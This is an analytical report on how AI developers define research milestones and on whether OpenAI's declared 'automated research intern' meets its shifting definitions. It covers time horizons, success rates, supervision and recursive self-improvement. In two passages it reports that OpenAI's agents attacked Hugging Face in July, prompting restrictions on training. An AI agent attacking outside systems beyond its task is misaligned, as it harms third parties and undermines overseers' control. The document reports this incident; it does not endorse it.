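# How AI developers define "research intern", "automated researcher" and "powerful AI" in their forecasts

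## What a research milestone has to specify

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable AI models, all forecast systems that will do research, but they name the stages differently. OpenAI set September 2026 as its target for an "automated research intern" and March 2028 for an "automated AI researcher". On 6 September 2026 it announced that it had the intern. Anthropic expects "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, a period that has now begun. Google DeepMind writes of autonomous research and of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that each developer defines differently.

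These terms leave out much of the detail needed to judge whether the companies' forecasts were right. For example, "research intern" could describe a person who tidies a dataset or one who writes half a paper.

### Forecast, goal and declaration

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability. A goal is something a company intends to achieve, and it can reasonably set one that it will probably miss. A declaration is a claim that the milestone has already been reached, so anyone can ask for the evidence immediately.

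OpenAI's September 2026 date has had all of these roles. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gave the date in October 2025, and a reporter for The Information, a technology news outlet, called it a "very specific prediction". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) called it a goal and declared that the company had met it, "according to our measurements".

Whether a milestone was a goal or a forecast changes what a miss would have meant. If Pachocki had put the chance at 60%, one miss would have been weak evidence against him, since four in ten such forecasts should fail. A missed goal might only show that the company had moved its staff to other work. Unlike an outside forecaster, a company with a goal can also assign more people and computers to the work and decide what the milestone's name covers. OpenAI defined "research intern" in the sentence right after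 it declared the goal met. That is a reason to look up the wording from before the deadline, though it is not a sign of bad faith.

### Capability, use and effect

Claims of progress also differ in whether they concern capability, use or effect. A capability claim concerns what a system can do. OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that the company's agents (models that act through tools, such as by writing and running code) finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. A claim about use concerns how much staff run the system. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices. A claim about effect is that research goes faster as a result.

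Measures of how much AI speeds up research can differ widely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). (AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces new AI systems.) Staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Over the year from October 2025, Anthropic's index of benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before. METR gave the staff ratings little weight, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, because people had put little effort into answering informal Slack polls and because one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's.

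Both numbers could be correct, because speeding up one stage of a project speeds up the whole project by less. Suppose a project has two stages of equal length and AI makes one of them 12 times as fast. The whole project then takes 54% of its former time, so it goes less than twice as fast, and nearly all of that time is spent on the stage AI didn't speed up. OpenAI gives the same warning about its own figures, saying that the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of the work and become the bottleneck.

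A claim about an effect also has to identify its cause. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, but it stresses that this number is very uncertain. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam cites a competing interpretation by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily resolve the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

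### Two kinds of "AI researcher"

The phrase "AI researcher" can mean either an AI that does research on any subject or an automated researcher that studies AI.

OpenAI's models have done research in the broad sense. *OpenAI publică rezultate în matematică, informatică și fizică*, a Romanian news report, describes two manuscripts that the company released after a large batch of mathematical results. One is about how waves behave, and the other, if its proof holds, would overturn a widely believed conjecture in computer science. The March 2028 goal is narrower, because OpenAI wants a system that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", where alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. The Information described this as AI that does research to improve itself.

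Success at either mathematics or AI research is poor evidence of success at the other. A proof is finished once somebody has checked it, and the system that found it never has to do it again. AI research involves keeping a training run going for weeks, or deciding which of many half-promising results deserves more computing time. Unlike a theorem about waves, it can also produce better AI that does more of the research on its successor. Anthropic's "powerful AI" covers most fields, so a system could satisfy OpenAI's wording and fall well short of Anthropic's.

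### Independence, phase by phase

How much of the work a system does without a human choosing, correcting or judging it is a question about many separate jobs. The research group Epoch AI has tried to list them. Its motive was that forecasters tend to extend whatever trend is easiest to measure, and that nobody had a good inventory of what AI research consists of. The standard American database of occupations, O*NET, has an entry for computer scientists, but one of its tasks is as broad as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), published on 17 June, proposes a finer list of over sixty tasks in six phases. OpenAI, which later sorted its own agents' work by them, spells the phases out:

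1. Decide: what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources.
2. Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
3. Build: code and datasets.
4. Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users.
5. Analyse: experiments, models, deployments and outside work.
6. Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The levels in between matter most for interpreting company claims. At 2, the AI "assists" while a human directs the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.

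On this scheme, a system can be more independent at some research tasks than at others, so a single word can't describe its independence. It might score 5 on watching training runs and 1 on choosing which runs to start. OpenAI's September definition puts the intern "under human direction", and the company adds that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Humans therefore keep the Decide phase and part of the Analyse phase.

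Some evidence suggests that models lag behind in the phases of research that call for judgement. METR added more open-ended tasks to its tests for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). This is one type of task, scored by one organisation's staff, but it is much closer to a senior researcher's work than fixing code is.

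Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are subjective. It also notes that future systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research and that a list of human tasks would therefore not cover.

### Time horizon and the success rate

Companies often describe a research task by its length. The usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times paid professionals on a set of tasks. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times, fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

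A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The human time measures a task's difficulty, and it depends on the person. METR's testers start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire would, and someone who already knew it would need less time.

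The required success rate can greatly change a model's time horizon. As tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, GPT-5's horizon when it came out in August 2025 was 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%.

In the sentence "the system can do tasks that take a few days", "a few days" can be taken to mean 24 working hours. With task length on a logarithmic scale, GPT-5's two figures determine a logistic curve (the S-shaped kind METR fits), which can be extended to other task lengths. Extending it this far goes well past the point where it is reliable, so the numbers only illustrate the size of the effect.

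| Rule for "can do" | What the curve gives for GPT-5 | Verdict on 24-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One success is enough | 13% chance on each task; about four chances in five of at least one success in a dozen tasks | Probably true |
| Half must succeed | Longest task: 2 hours 17 minutes | False |
| Nearly all (95%) must succeed | Longest task: under 4 minutes | False by a factor of several hundred |

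The model and the sentence are the same under each rule, but which rule is fair depends on what the claim is for. One success is a reasonable standard for a mathematical discovery, because a wrong proof wastes only the time it takes to reject it. It is a poor standard for an intern, because if half of an intern's finished work is wrong and nobody knows which half, somebody has to check all of it, which removes most of the intern's independence.

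A threshold of "half" is ambiguous unless the milestone says how successes are counted. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It would score much higher if a task counted as solved after at least one success in six tries than if each try were counted separately.

### Fixing the rules in advance

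Forecasters call the repair operationalisation: restating a vague claim in terms that someone could observe to be true or false. The restatement becomes useful for scoring a forecast once it has resolution criteria, which are rules, fixed beforehand, for deciding whether the forecast came true. An invented example for the research intern might run like this:

> By 30 September 2026, a named OpenAI model completes at least 20 of 40 AI research tasks, with one attempt at each. An outside body draws the tasks from real projects, and each took a skilled researcher 16 to 40 hours. No human steps in after the first instruction. Three outside researchers grade the results without knowing whether a person or a model produced them. If the model completes fewer than 20, or nobody runs the test by that date, the forecast has failed.

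Each clause in the specification prevents a problem that real claims have had or could have. A milestone needs both a date and a named system because companies use models internally that the public has never seen. METR's findings at Anthropic rest partly on three such models. A forecast about what exists inside a company can come true without any outsider being able to tell.

The task set matters as much as the success rate. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and revised others in January 2026, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% with no change in the model. The difference between test suites and real work is far larger. Naam calculates that at 80% success AI handles tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, compared with hours on METR's suite. The OpenAI figure is rough because it includes his own adjustment for ambiguous requests and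 faulty tools, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap. The mix of work also matters, since OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but on 25% of jobs writing code to serve models. In the months before OpenAI's declaration, METR's page warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so its public measurements did not reliably extend to tasks of "a few days".

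A forecast has to specify whether a human may intervene during a task to correct or redirect the system. In its September post, OpenAI counted tasks as successes even when a researcher had intervened, while the November figures are for agents working alone. Both are legitimate measures, but they measure different things.

A milestone also has to specify who judges whether it has been met. In 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, asked about progress towards the intern, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. This informal test had one judge and no task list. In November Epoch AI tried six models, including newer ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, on its own staff's real work, and none met its standard for an employee. The two verdicts don't contradict each other, because the models, tasks and standards all differ, but a reader who saw only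 one would get the wrong idea of how settled the matter is.

Whether a milestone has been reached can depend on who judges it, as happened with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* recounts that the company set the threshold at AI speeding up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached it. METR then estimated that progress was running at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report and the policy together and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. The two judgments may differ partly because of real change between August and October, but they also differ because the threshold falls within METR's range, which leaves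 the result to the judge's interpretation.

Company milestones most need the last clause, which defines a miss. Without it, a developer can let the deadline pass without comment, or call some other achievement from the same month the milestone. Counting an unrun test as a failure puts the burden of proof on the developer, which made the claim and is the only party with access to the system.

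## How OpenAI has defined its research intern and automated researcher

OpenAI's leaders first stated its two goals in a few sentences during a livestream on 28 October 2025 about the company's new corporate structure (OpenAI, 2025). They called these internal research goals, and have since described them in a social media post, two interviews and a written announcement, each time in somewhat different words.

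### October 2025

On the livestream, before presenting the goals, Jakub Pachocki said that current models had a time horizon of "about five hours" of human work. He pointed to their results at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils whose rounds last five hours. This estimate is generous, because METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5 was less than half as long and contest problems come with a complete specification and an automatic marker, which research problems rarely have. Pachocki expected the horizon to keep growing, partly because models could use far more computing power on each problem. He said "you should be okay using entire data centers" for problems as important as scientific breakthroughs.

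Based on this argument, OpenAI planned to have, by September 2026, "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using "a significant amount of compute". By March 2028 it hoped to have a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". Pachocki also mentioned a "fully automated AI researcher" in the same sentence. The two phrases could describe different systems, but OpenAI has since treated them as describing the same one.

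Pachocki gave no task length for either system and no success rate. He didn't say what the later projects would be larger than.

Both Pachocki and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hedged the dates. Pachocki said that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". Altman thought it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" by the first date and a "legitimate AI researcher" by the second. He recalled that the company had "set goals and missed them miserably before". People use "plausible" for chances of both 20% and 70%, so nobody could have scored Altman's forecast, whatever the outcome. He was firmer about the effort, which he called "the core thrust of our research program".

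Altman restated the goals in a post on X the next day. This time he described the intern as an "automated AI research intern" "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the processors that train and run AI models, and the later system as "a true automated AI researcher". He warned that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal".

Apart from the dates, the GPU figure was the only number either man attached to the intern. It could mean a single intern using all those chips on one hard problem, which would fit Pachocki's remark about data centres, or thousands of copies each doing a modest job for a different researcher, which would fit the word "intern" better. The post also predicted that AI systems might make small discoveries in 2026 and big ones in 2028, but Altman didn't make discoveries a condition of either goal.

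### Spring 2026

Pachocki explained the goals further in two interviews. The first, with MIT Technology Review, was published on 20 March in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), which described the later system as fully automated, made of agents, and able to tackle large, complex problems on its own. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on the interview and quoted Pachocki as saying that the intern would be a system "you can delegate tasks to", and that those tasks "would take a person a few days".

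This gave the intern a task length, which the October statements had lacked. If "a few days" means 24 working hours, OpenAI needed to increase the task length almost fivefold from Pachocki's five hours in about eleven months, doubling it a little faster than every five months. Another eighteen months at that pace would bring it to roughly two months of full-time work by March 2028. That is one estimate of the size of the "larger research projects", for which OpenAI hasn't given a figure. It assumes that growth stays steady and that Pachocki's starting figure was right.

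The Decoder also reported that the 2028 system would work independently on problems in fields such as mathematics and physics. That scope is broader than in the livestream, where Pachocki introduced the goals by asking how automated research would affect OpenAI's own work, or later, when OpenAI named deep learning and alignment. The report is a journalist's summary, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI had widened the goal.

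Pachocki gave the fuller explanation in the second interview, Unsupervised Learning's podcast episode *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (9 April 2026). The host asked how he would know that the intern had arrived, and what workflow he would look at. Pachocki compared the intern with a full automated researcher but did not give a test. He said an intern differs in "the span of time that we would have it work mostly autonomously" or in how specific a task people have to give it.

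To illustrate the second difference, he said a researcher might bring the intern a particular idea for improving a model or running an evaluation differently, and the intern would carry it out. He thought OpenAI already had most of the pieces for this and mainly needed to put them together. He did not expect a system "this year" that people could simply tell to "go solve alignment".

Later in the conversation he made a third distinction, based on supervision. Someone who wanted to build "something bigger" with an intern would probably still supervise it, keep the overall plan in mind and recognise which building blocks fit.

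These differences are all matters of degree. Pachocki expected "a pretty continual evolution" from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, towards systems that run for longer with more autonomy. If he was right, the change from coding tool to intern would be gradual, and OpenAI would have to decide when to start calling its system an intern.

Pachocki also measured time differently in the two interviews. In March, he talked about how long a task would take a person. In April, he talked about how long the system itself works alone, and said that models able to do so "for a couple days" were not far off. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do, so a system that completed a three-day human task in an afternoon, but had never worked alone overnight, would meet only the March description. A system that ran unattended for two days on something a person could finish in a morning would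 meet only the April one.

This definition is loose enough that even light editing can change it. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, a copyedited version of the conversation published by The Transcript Desk, gives the span as the time that "the system can work autonomously". It omits the word "mostly" and changes Pachocki's "or" between the two differences to "and". Anyone who relied on this version would hold OpenAI to a stricter standard than Pachocki set.

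### The definition of 6 September 2026

When OpenAI declared the goal met, it defined the research intern in writing as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some "that would take a skilled researcher a few days". OpenAI did not name the model or product it had in mind.

| What the goal specified for the intern | October 2025 | September 2026 |
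|---|---|---|
| Effect on OpenAI's researchers | It must "meaningfully accelerate" them | None |
| Kind of task | None | "Well-defined" research tasks |
| Length of task | None | Some take a skilled researcher a few days |
| People's part in the work | None | They direct it |
| Computing power | "Hundreds of thousands of GPUs" | None |
| Success rate | None | None |

The first row shows the biggest change. In October 2025 the intern had to have an effect, speeding up OpenAI's researchers, while in September 2026 it only had to have a capability. The September definition can be harder to meet in some cases. A very good autocomplete tool might speed up researchers without completing a single research task, so it could pass a loose reading of the October wording and fail the September one. But an effect is much harder to demonstrate than a capability, because somebody has to estimate how fast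 the work would have gone without AI.

Elsewhere in the September post, OpenAI still claimed an effect. It reported a broad impression among its staff that agents "are meaningfully accelerating research progress", which is very close to Pachocki's phrase from the livestream, but said only that its data were consistent with that impression. Anyone judging whether OpenAI has met the goal as Pachocki first stated it therefore has to rely partly on its employees' impressions.

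OpenAI has not replaced the GPU figure. It now reports agent use in dollars per researcher and in hours of running time, and neither can be converted into a number of chips without knowing much more about how the company runs its models. There is a good reason to leave the figure out, because it measured what the intern would consume, and a company that got the same research from a tenth of the chips would have done better. However, it was the only part of Altman's version that an auditor could have counted.

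The task length also changed. In March, the tasks had to take "a person" a few days. By September, this had become "a skilled researcher", which is stricter because most people would take longer than an expert to do the same job. But the September definition was also looser, because the length described only some of the tasks that one could delegate to the intern, rather than those tasks in general. Without a success rate, a few successes at that length could be enough to meet it.

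### Which limits were public before the deadline

"Well-defined" and "under human direction" make the milestone considerably easier to reach, so it matters whether OpenAI had announced these limits before it claimed success. Pachocki and Altman used neither phrase when they stated the goal in October 2025, nor did Pachocki when he described it the following spring.

However, the idea behind these limits was public by 9 April. On the podcast, Pachocki described a researcher who arrives with "this particular idea" and hands it over, a clear example of a well-defined task under human direction. Listeners could tell, five months before the deadline, that the intern would not choose its own problems. The word "intern" had always suggested this too. OpenAI did not invent the limits at the last moment to fit its results, although Pachocki spelled them out almost halfway through the period, when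 he knew much more about what the models could do than he had in October.

OpenAI's September definition keeps the narrow tasks but leaves out another part of Pachocki's April answer. He had said that the intern would work "mostly autonomously", though for a shorter span than the full researcher. This omission is harder to excuse than the late wording, because OpenAI's evidence was weakest on autonomy. By the company's own count, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

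### Autonomy and supervision in the 2028 goal

OpenAI also changed its description of the automated AI researcher on the same day. It wrote that it aimed to build one "that can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. The new description did not include the terms "autonomously", "larger research projects" or "fully".

The old and new descriptions can both be true of one system. A doctoral student, for example, may run a year-long project alone while a supervisor reads a monthly report and can stop the work. OpenAI also wrote only that the system "can" work under supervision, which leaves open whether it could work without it. But the two descriptions suggest different ratings on Epoch AI's scale. "Fully automated" sounds like a 5, where humans have little or no involvement, while the description of a 4 includes supervised work.

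OpenAI was arguably clarifying its plans rather than lowering its ambitions. In the same paragraph, it used "direction" for the intern and "supervision" for the researcher. Directing someone means telling them what to do, while supervising them can mean only watching their work, so the later system still looks more independent. The company also had a new reason to promise oversight. In July its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had paused some of its training in response.

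In *An Alien Mind*, an essay that OpenAI published on the same day, Pachocki (2026) wrote that early results on reasoning models in 2023 convinced him that he would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in his lifetime. In a later passage, quoted by Kahn (2026) in the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, he argued that the core challenge of automating AI research is doing it "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process", rather than getting there. On this view, OpenAI would supervise an automated researcher even if the system could manage without supervision.

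The best evidence on the other side is Pachocki's own podcast interview. In April he distinguished an intern from "an autonomous researcher" by its need for supervision. If that distinction still holds, a system that needs supervision in 2028 would be an intern that takes on longer tasks.

OpenAI more likely intended the September wording as a clarification, but it is a weaker standard for judging what OpenAI has achieved by March 2028. A system that carries out a three-month project but goes off course every week until a researcher redirects it would meet the September description, because it works under human supervision, but few people would say that it delivered the project autonomously. A system that finishes the same project while researchers read its logs and never have to step in would meet both descriptions. To separate the two cases, OpenAI would have to state how much supervision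 the system may need, rather than how much it will get.

### How the press read the definitions

Some news reports described the 2028 system as more independent than OpenAI had. Kahn wrote in Fortune that it "could set its own research questions" and run experiments with less human input or supervision. OpenAI did not say this in its September post.

Kahn's inference has some basis. Pachocki said on Unsupervised Learning that if a problem takes a year, what to do on the first day "is a pretty open-ended problem", even when everybody agrees on what would count as solving it. A system that delivers a large project has to settle many such smaller questions itself. OpenAI's statements support the idea that the system would choose questions within a project, but they don't address whether it would choose the project. Even in Pachocki's most ambitious example, a system that solves alignment, a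 person has picked alignment.

But the reports understated the intern's abilities. Kahn quoted the definition without the clause about tasks of a few days, the only part that anyone could measure. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* said in its headline that the intern would do "menial tasks", a strange description of work that could take a skilled researcher most of a week. The same article called the 2028 system "fully automated", restoring a word that OpenAI had just left out. A reader of these two articles would imagine a less capable intern and a more autonomous researcher than OpenAI described, and so a much larger gap between them.

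The Decoder had written that the intern was set to "ship" in September, as if it were a product. OpenAI's leaders had presented it as an internal goal, and in September the company said it had such a system but did not announce a launch.

### Whether March 2028 still stands

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI reaffirmed its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, reporting "strong progress" towards it. Pachocki's essay contains reasons both to believe and to doubt the March 2028 date.

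The forum thread *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI* reproduces a passage in which Pachocki cited internal results for his "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that speeds up the development of later AI. He thought that if AI stayed on its current path, systems of the next few years were likely to "increasingly drive their own development". *an alien mind jakub pachocki warns us*, a LessWrong commentary that openly paraphrases his essay, restates this as an expectation of recursive self-improvement within a few years. Pachocki's own wording was more careful, since "could be sustained" leaves room for a decision not to sustain it.

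He wanted that leeway. Kahn quotes him as writing that the scaling of AI systems "has to be constrained by our confidence in safety", and that he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. So OpenAI could miss its March 2028 goal on purpose. This would reveal very little about whether the technology could have been ready, and outsiders would have trouble telling it from an ordinary failure unless OpenAI had announced the slowdown beforehand.

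OpenAI published its second report on research acceleration in November 2026. The introduction and list of main findings neither repeat nor withdraw the 2028 date, but they include a new disclaimer that the company's reporting "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). OpenAI defines RSI in the report as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. By that definition, the intern that Pachocki promised in 2025 was already a small part of RSI, because it was meant to accelerate researchers who build AI. The disclaimer therefore covers only "full" RSI. OpenAI does not explain in that passage how an automated AI researcher would stop short of full RSI, though the most natural answer is that humans would continue to supervise it.

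According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's specialists said in the November report that the key ideas behind two of the company's recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had still come mostly from people. Specialists in safety and in post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, credited people with all the main ideas. Specialists in pre-training, the first and largest stage, had worked out some solutions with Codex, and one said that the agent had suggested important ideas. Staff still thought they were better than AI at picking promising directions, though one pre-training specialist was not at all sure that this would last.

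This gap might not prevent OpenAI from meeting its 2028 goal. A system that autonomously delivered large projects based entirely on other people's ideas would satisfy even Pachocki's wording from October 2025. It would fall short only under Kahn's reading, in which the researcher also decides what to study.

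## OpenAI's claim to have reached the research intern goal

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared that it had reached the goal, based on "our measurements", but it didn't say which measurements showed this. Its post gives many figures on how its researchers use coding agents, but no test with a pass mark. Readers have to work out for themselves how the figures relate to the definition, which requires well-defined research tasks, human direction, and some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

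Gear Live (2026), a technology site, objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured the results and graded them itself. It also said the evidence mostly concerned spending and volume, which is true of about half the measures.

### Spending and running time

By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of computing a day through coding agents, and the member at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI priced this use at its API rates, the rates outside customers pay. It counts everyone in the organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and its data cover most but not all agent use.

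These sums measure how much work people gave the agents, and an agent that runs all night without making progress can cost as much as one that solves the problem. By October the median had reached $2,400 a day, four times the August figure, but this doesn't mean that the agents had become four times as capable in two months. Use of agents also grew outside OpenAI. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that agent-based programming had taken off at OpenAI in 2026 as it had for "pretty much everyone else". If use grew just as much in ordinary software teams, that growth can't distinguish a research intern from a good coding tool.

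The most widely quoted figure is 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI calculated it by adding up the time that all its agents spent running, converting the total into eight-hour days and comparing it with the hours its research staff worked. Until June, the agents' total was smaller than the staff's. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, warned that the ratio may sound like three additional researchers for each human one. But 3.1 eight-hour days are 24.8 hours, so OpenAI would get roughly the same ratio if each person at work kept one agent running around the clock.

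The figure of 3.1 overstates the work done because running time includes time agents spent on tasks they failed. It also understates the work because agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The size of each effect is unknown, so nobody can convert agent-workdays into researchers. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* says the figure had risen to 5.7 per researcher when OpenAI next reported it. Neither figure measures whether a single agent can finish a task of a few days.

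### Experiments and signs of faster research

OpenAI also counted experiments per "active experimenter" and said that August 2026 had the highest figure since tracking began in January 2025. This count measures research more directly than spending does, but a researcher can double it by splitting one large experiment into two small ones. OpenAI also noted that its available computing power had grown a great deal since 2025, and people with more chips would run more experiments even if their agents had not improved.

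Researchers set their record in August, when OpenAI was holding back some of its most important work. After OpenAI discovered in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it shut down the service that ran its training environments and brought it back with heavy restrictions. On 7 August it restricted GPT-6 Astra, then its most advanced model, to more secure environments. Over the following week, the processors allotted to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by a further 59.2%, while the allotment to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. The number of experiments can apparently rise while work on the best model slows down.

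OpenAI offered better evidence that agents had taken over one job from people. Several teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Daily posts also fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel to which the questions had moved. This troubleshooting is useful and fits the words "well-defined", but it is support work, and a typical help-desk question doesn't take a skilled researcher several days to answer.

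In November OpenAI published a survey relevant to its original promise, made in October 2025, that the intern would speed up its researchers. The company asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, someone who considers the 40% cut an even trade must think agents make the remaining staff about 1.7 times as productive. But the trade was hypothetical, and METR gave little weight to similar self-assessments at Anthropic.

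OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than these metrics. It calls its measurement efforts "still preliminary". The amount of code its teams write has also risen, but OpenAI describes that figure as easy to collect and hard to interpret.

### Types of work and success rates

To find out what researchers used agents for, OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) by Epoch AI's six phases of research. In January, the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of what the agents wrote.

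This breakdown is weak evidence for the part of the definition about human direction. It suggests that people were still doing nearly all the planning, but planning would have a small share of tokens even if agents did a good deal of it. A decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the code for the project that replaces it may run to thousands of lines. OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities and judge the results is stronger evidence.

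The success rates are the post's only direct measure of whether agents carry out research tasks. OpenAI used an AI agent to examine what researchers had asked for and judge whether their agents had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups.

OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This was reasonable, since guessing would have added noise, but it probably removed more of the open-ended work, where people would also disagree about what counts as success. The remaining tasks resemble the "well-defined" ones in the definition more than research in general. The researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, presumably with some idea of what agents could handle, so the success rates don't apply to their work as a whole.

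The classifier may also have been too lenient, since it would count flawed work as a success if it missed the mistakes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, citing OpenAI's November update, reports that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention, and wrote that agents "still require significant human steering". The September definition allows for direction, but the figure doesn't show how much of the work the agents did. On a task that would take her six hours alone, a researcher who spends ten minutes correcting the agent saves nearly all of her time, while one who spends four hours saves a third of it and does much of the research herself.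 Both cases count as successes with at least one intervention, but few people would say that an intern who needed four hours of help had carried out the task.

### Tasks that would take days

The clause about tasks of "a few days" is the most demanding part of the definition, and OpenAI gave the least evidence for it. The longest tasks with a result in the text of the post take four to eight hours, at most one working day. OpenAI gave no success rate, number of attempts or example for anything that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its chart of success over time also left out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which would hide multi-day tasks if researchers rarely delegated them.

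Some anecdotes concern longer work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, Jakub Pachocki said in March that AI could do experiments over a weekend that used to take him a week of coding, but that he wouldn't let it "take the reins and design the whole thing". This closely matches the definition, including the human direction, and he said it six months before the deadline. According to TechRadar, OpenAI said in November that agents had helped researchers test experimental tools in one day instead of several. Both accounts come from OpenAI, and neither includes how often such attempts fail.

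OpenAI's later data allow a rough estimate of that. By October, its agents working alone completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 23% and 13% in March. Fitting an S-shaped curve to the two October figures, as METR does with its own results, gives a success rate of about 17% on tasks of 24 hours, or three working days. The March figures give about 3%. The estimate could be badly wrong because it extends the curve to tasks three times as long as any in the data. A researcher's help would also raise the success rate. But the estimate suggests that by autumn OpenAI's agents, working alone, could complete some tasks of this length but failed at most of them.

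That would be enough for the September definition, but not for a stronger version that appeared a month later in a paper on automated AI research, which Pachocki co-signed in a personal capacity. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, says the paper states that OpenAI's systems "systematically" completed research tasks that would have taken its staff days. The English original may be milder. But "systematically" refers to how often agents succeed, and OpenAI's September post gives no success rate for tasks of that length.

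### Naam's 15-minute figure

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post from September 2026, used the same data to reach a much less favorable estimate. He noted that OpenAI's agents succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimated that their success rate fell to 80% at a task length of roughly 15 minutes, both in July and over the first seven months of the year.

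Naam compared this with benchmarks. METR had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, he used a rule of thumb that converts a general capability score into a time horizon and got about four hours, roughly 16 times the horizon inside OpenAI. He acknowledged that the tasks were different and that this wasn't an "apples-to-apples comparison", but he thought the gap was too large for the difference in tasks to explain.

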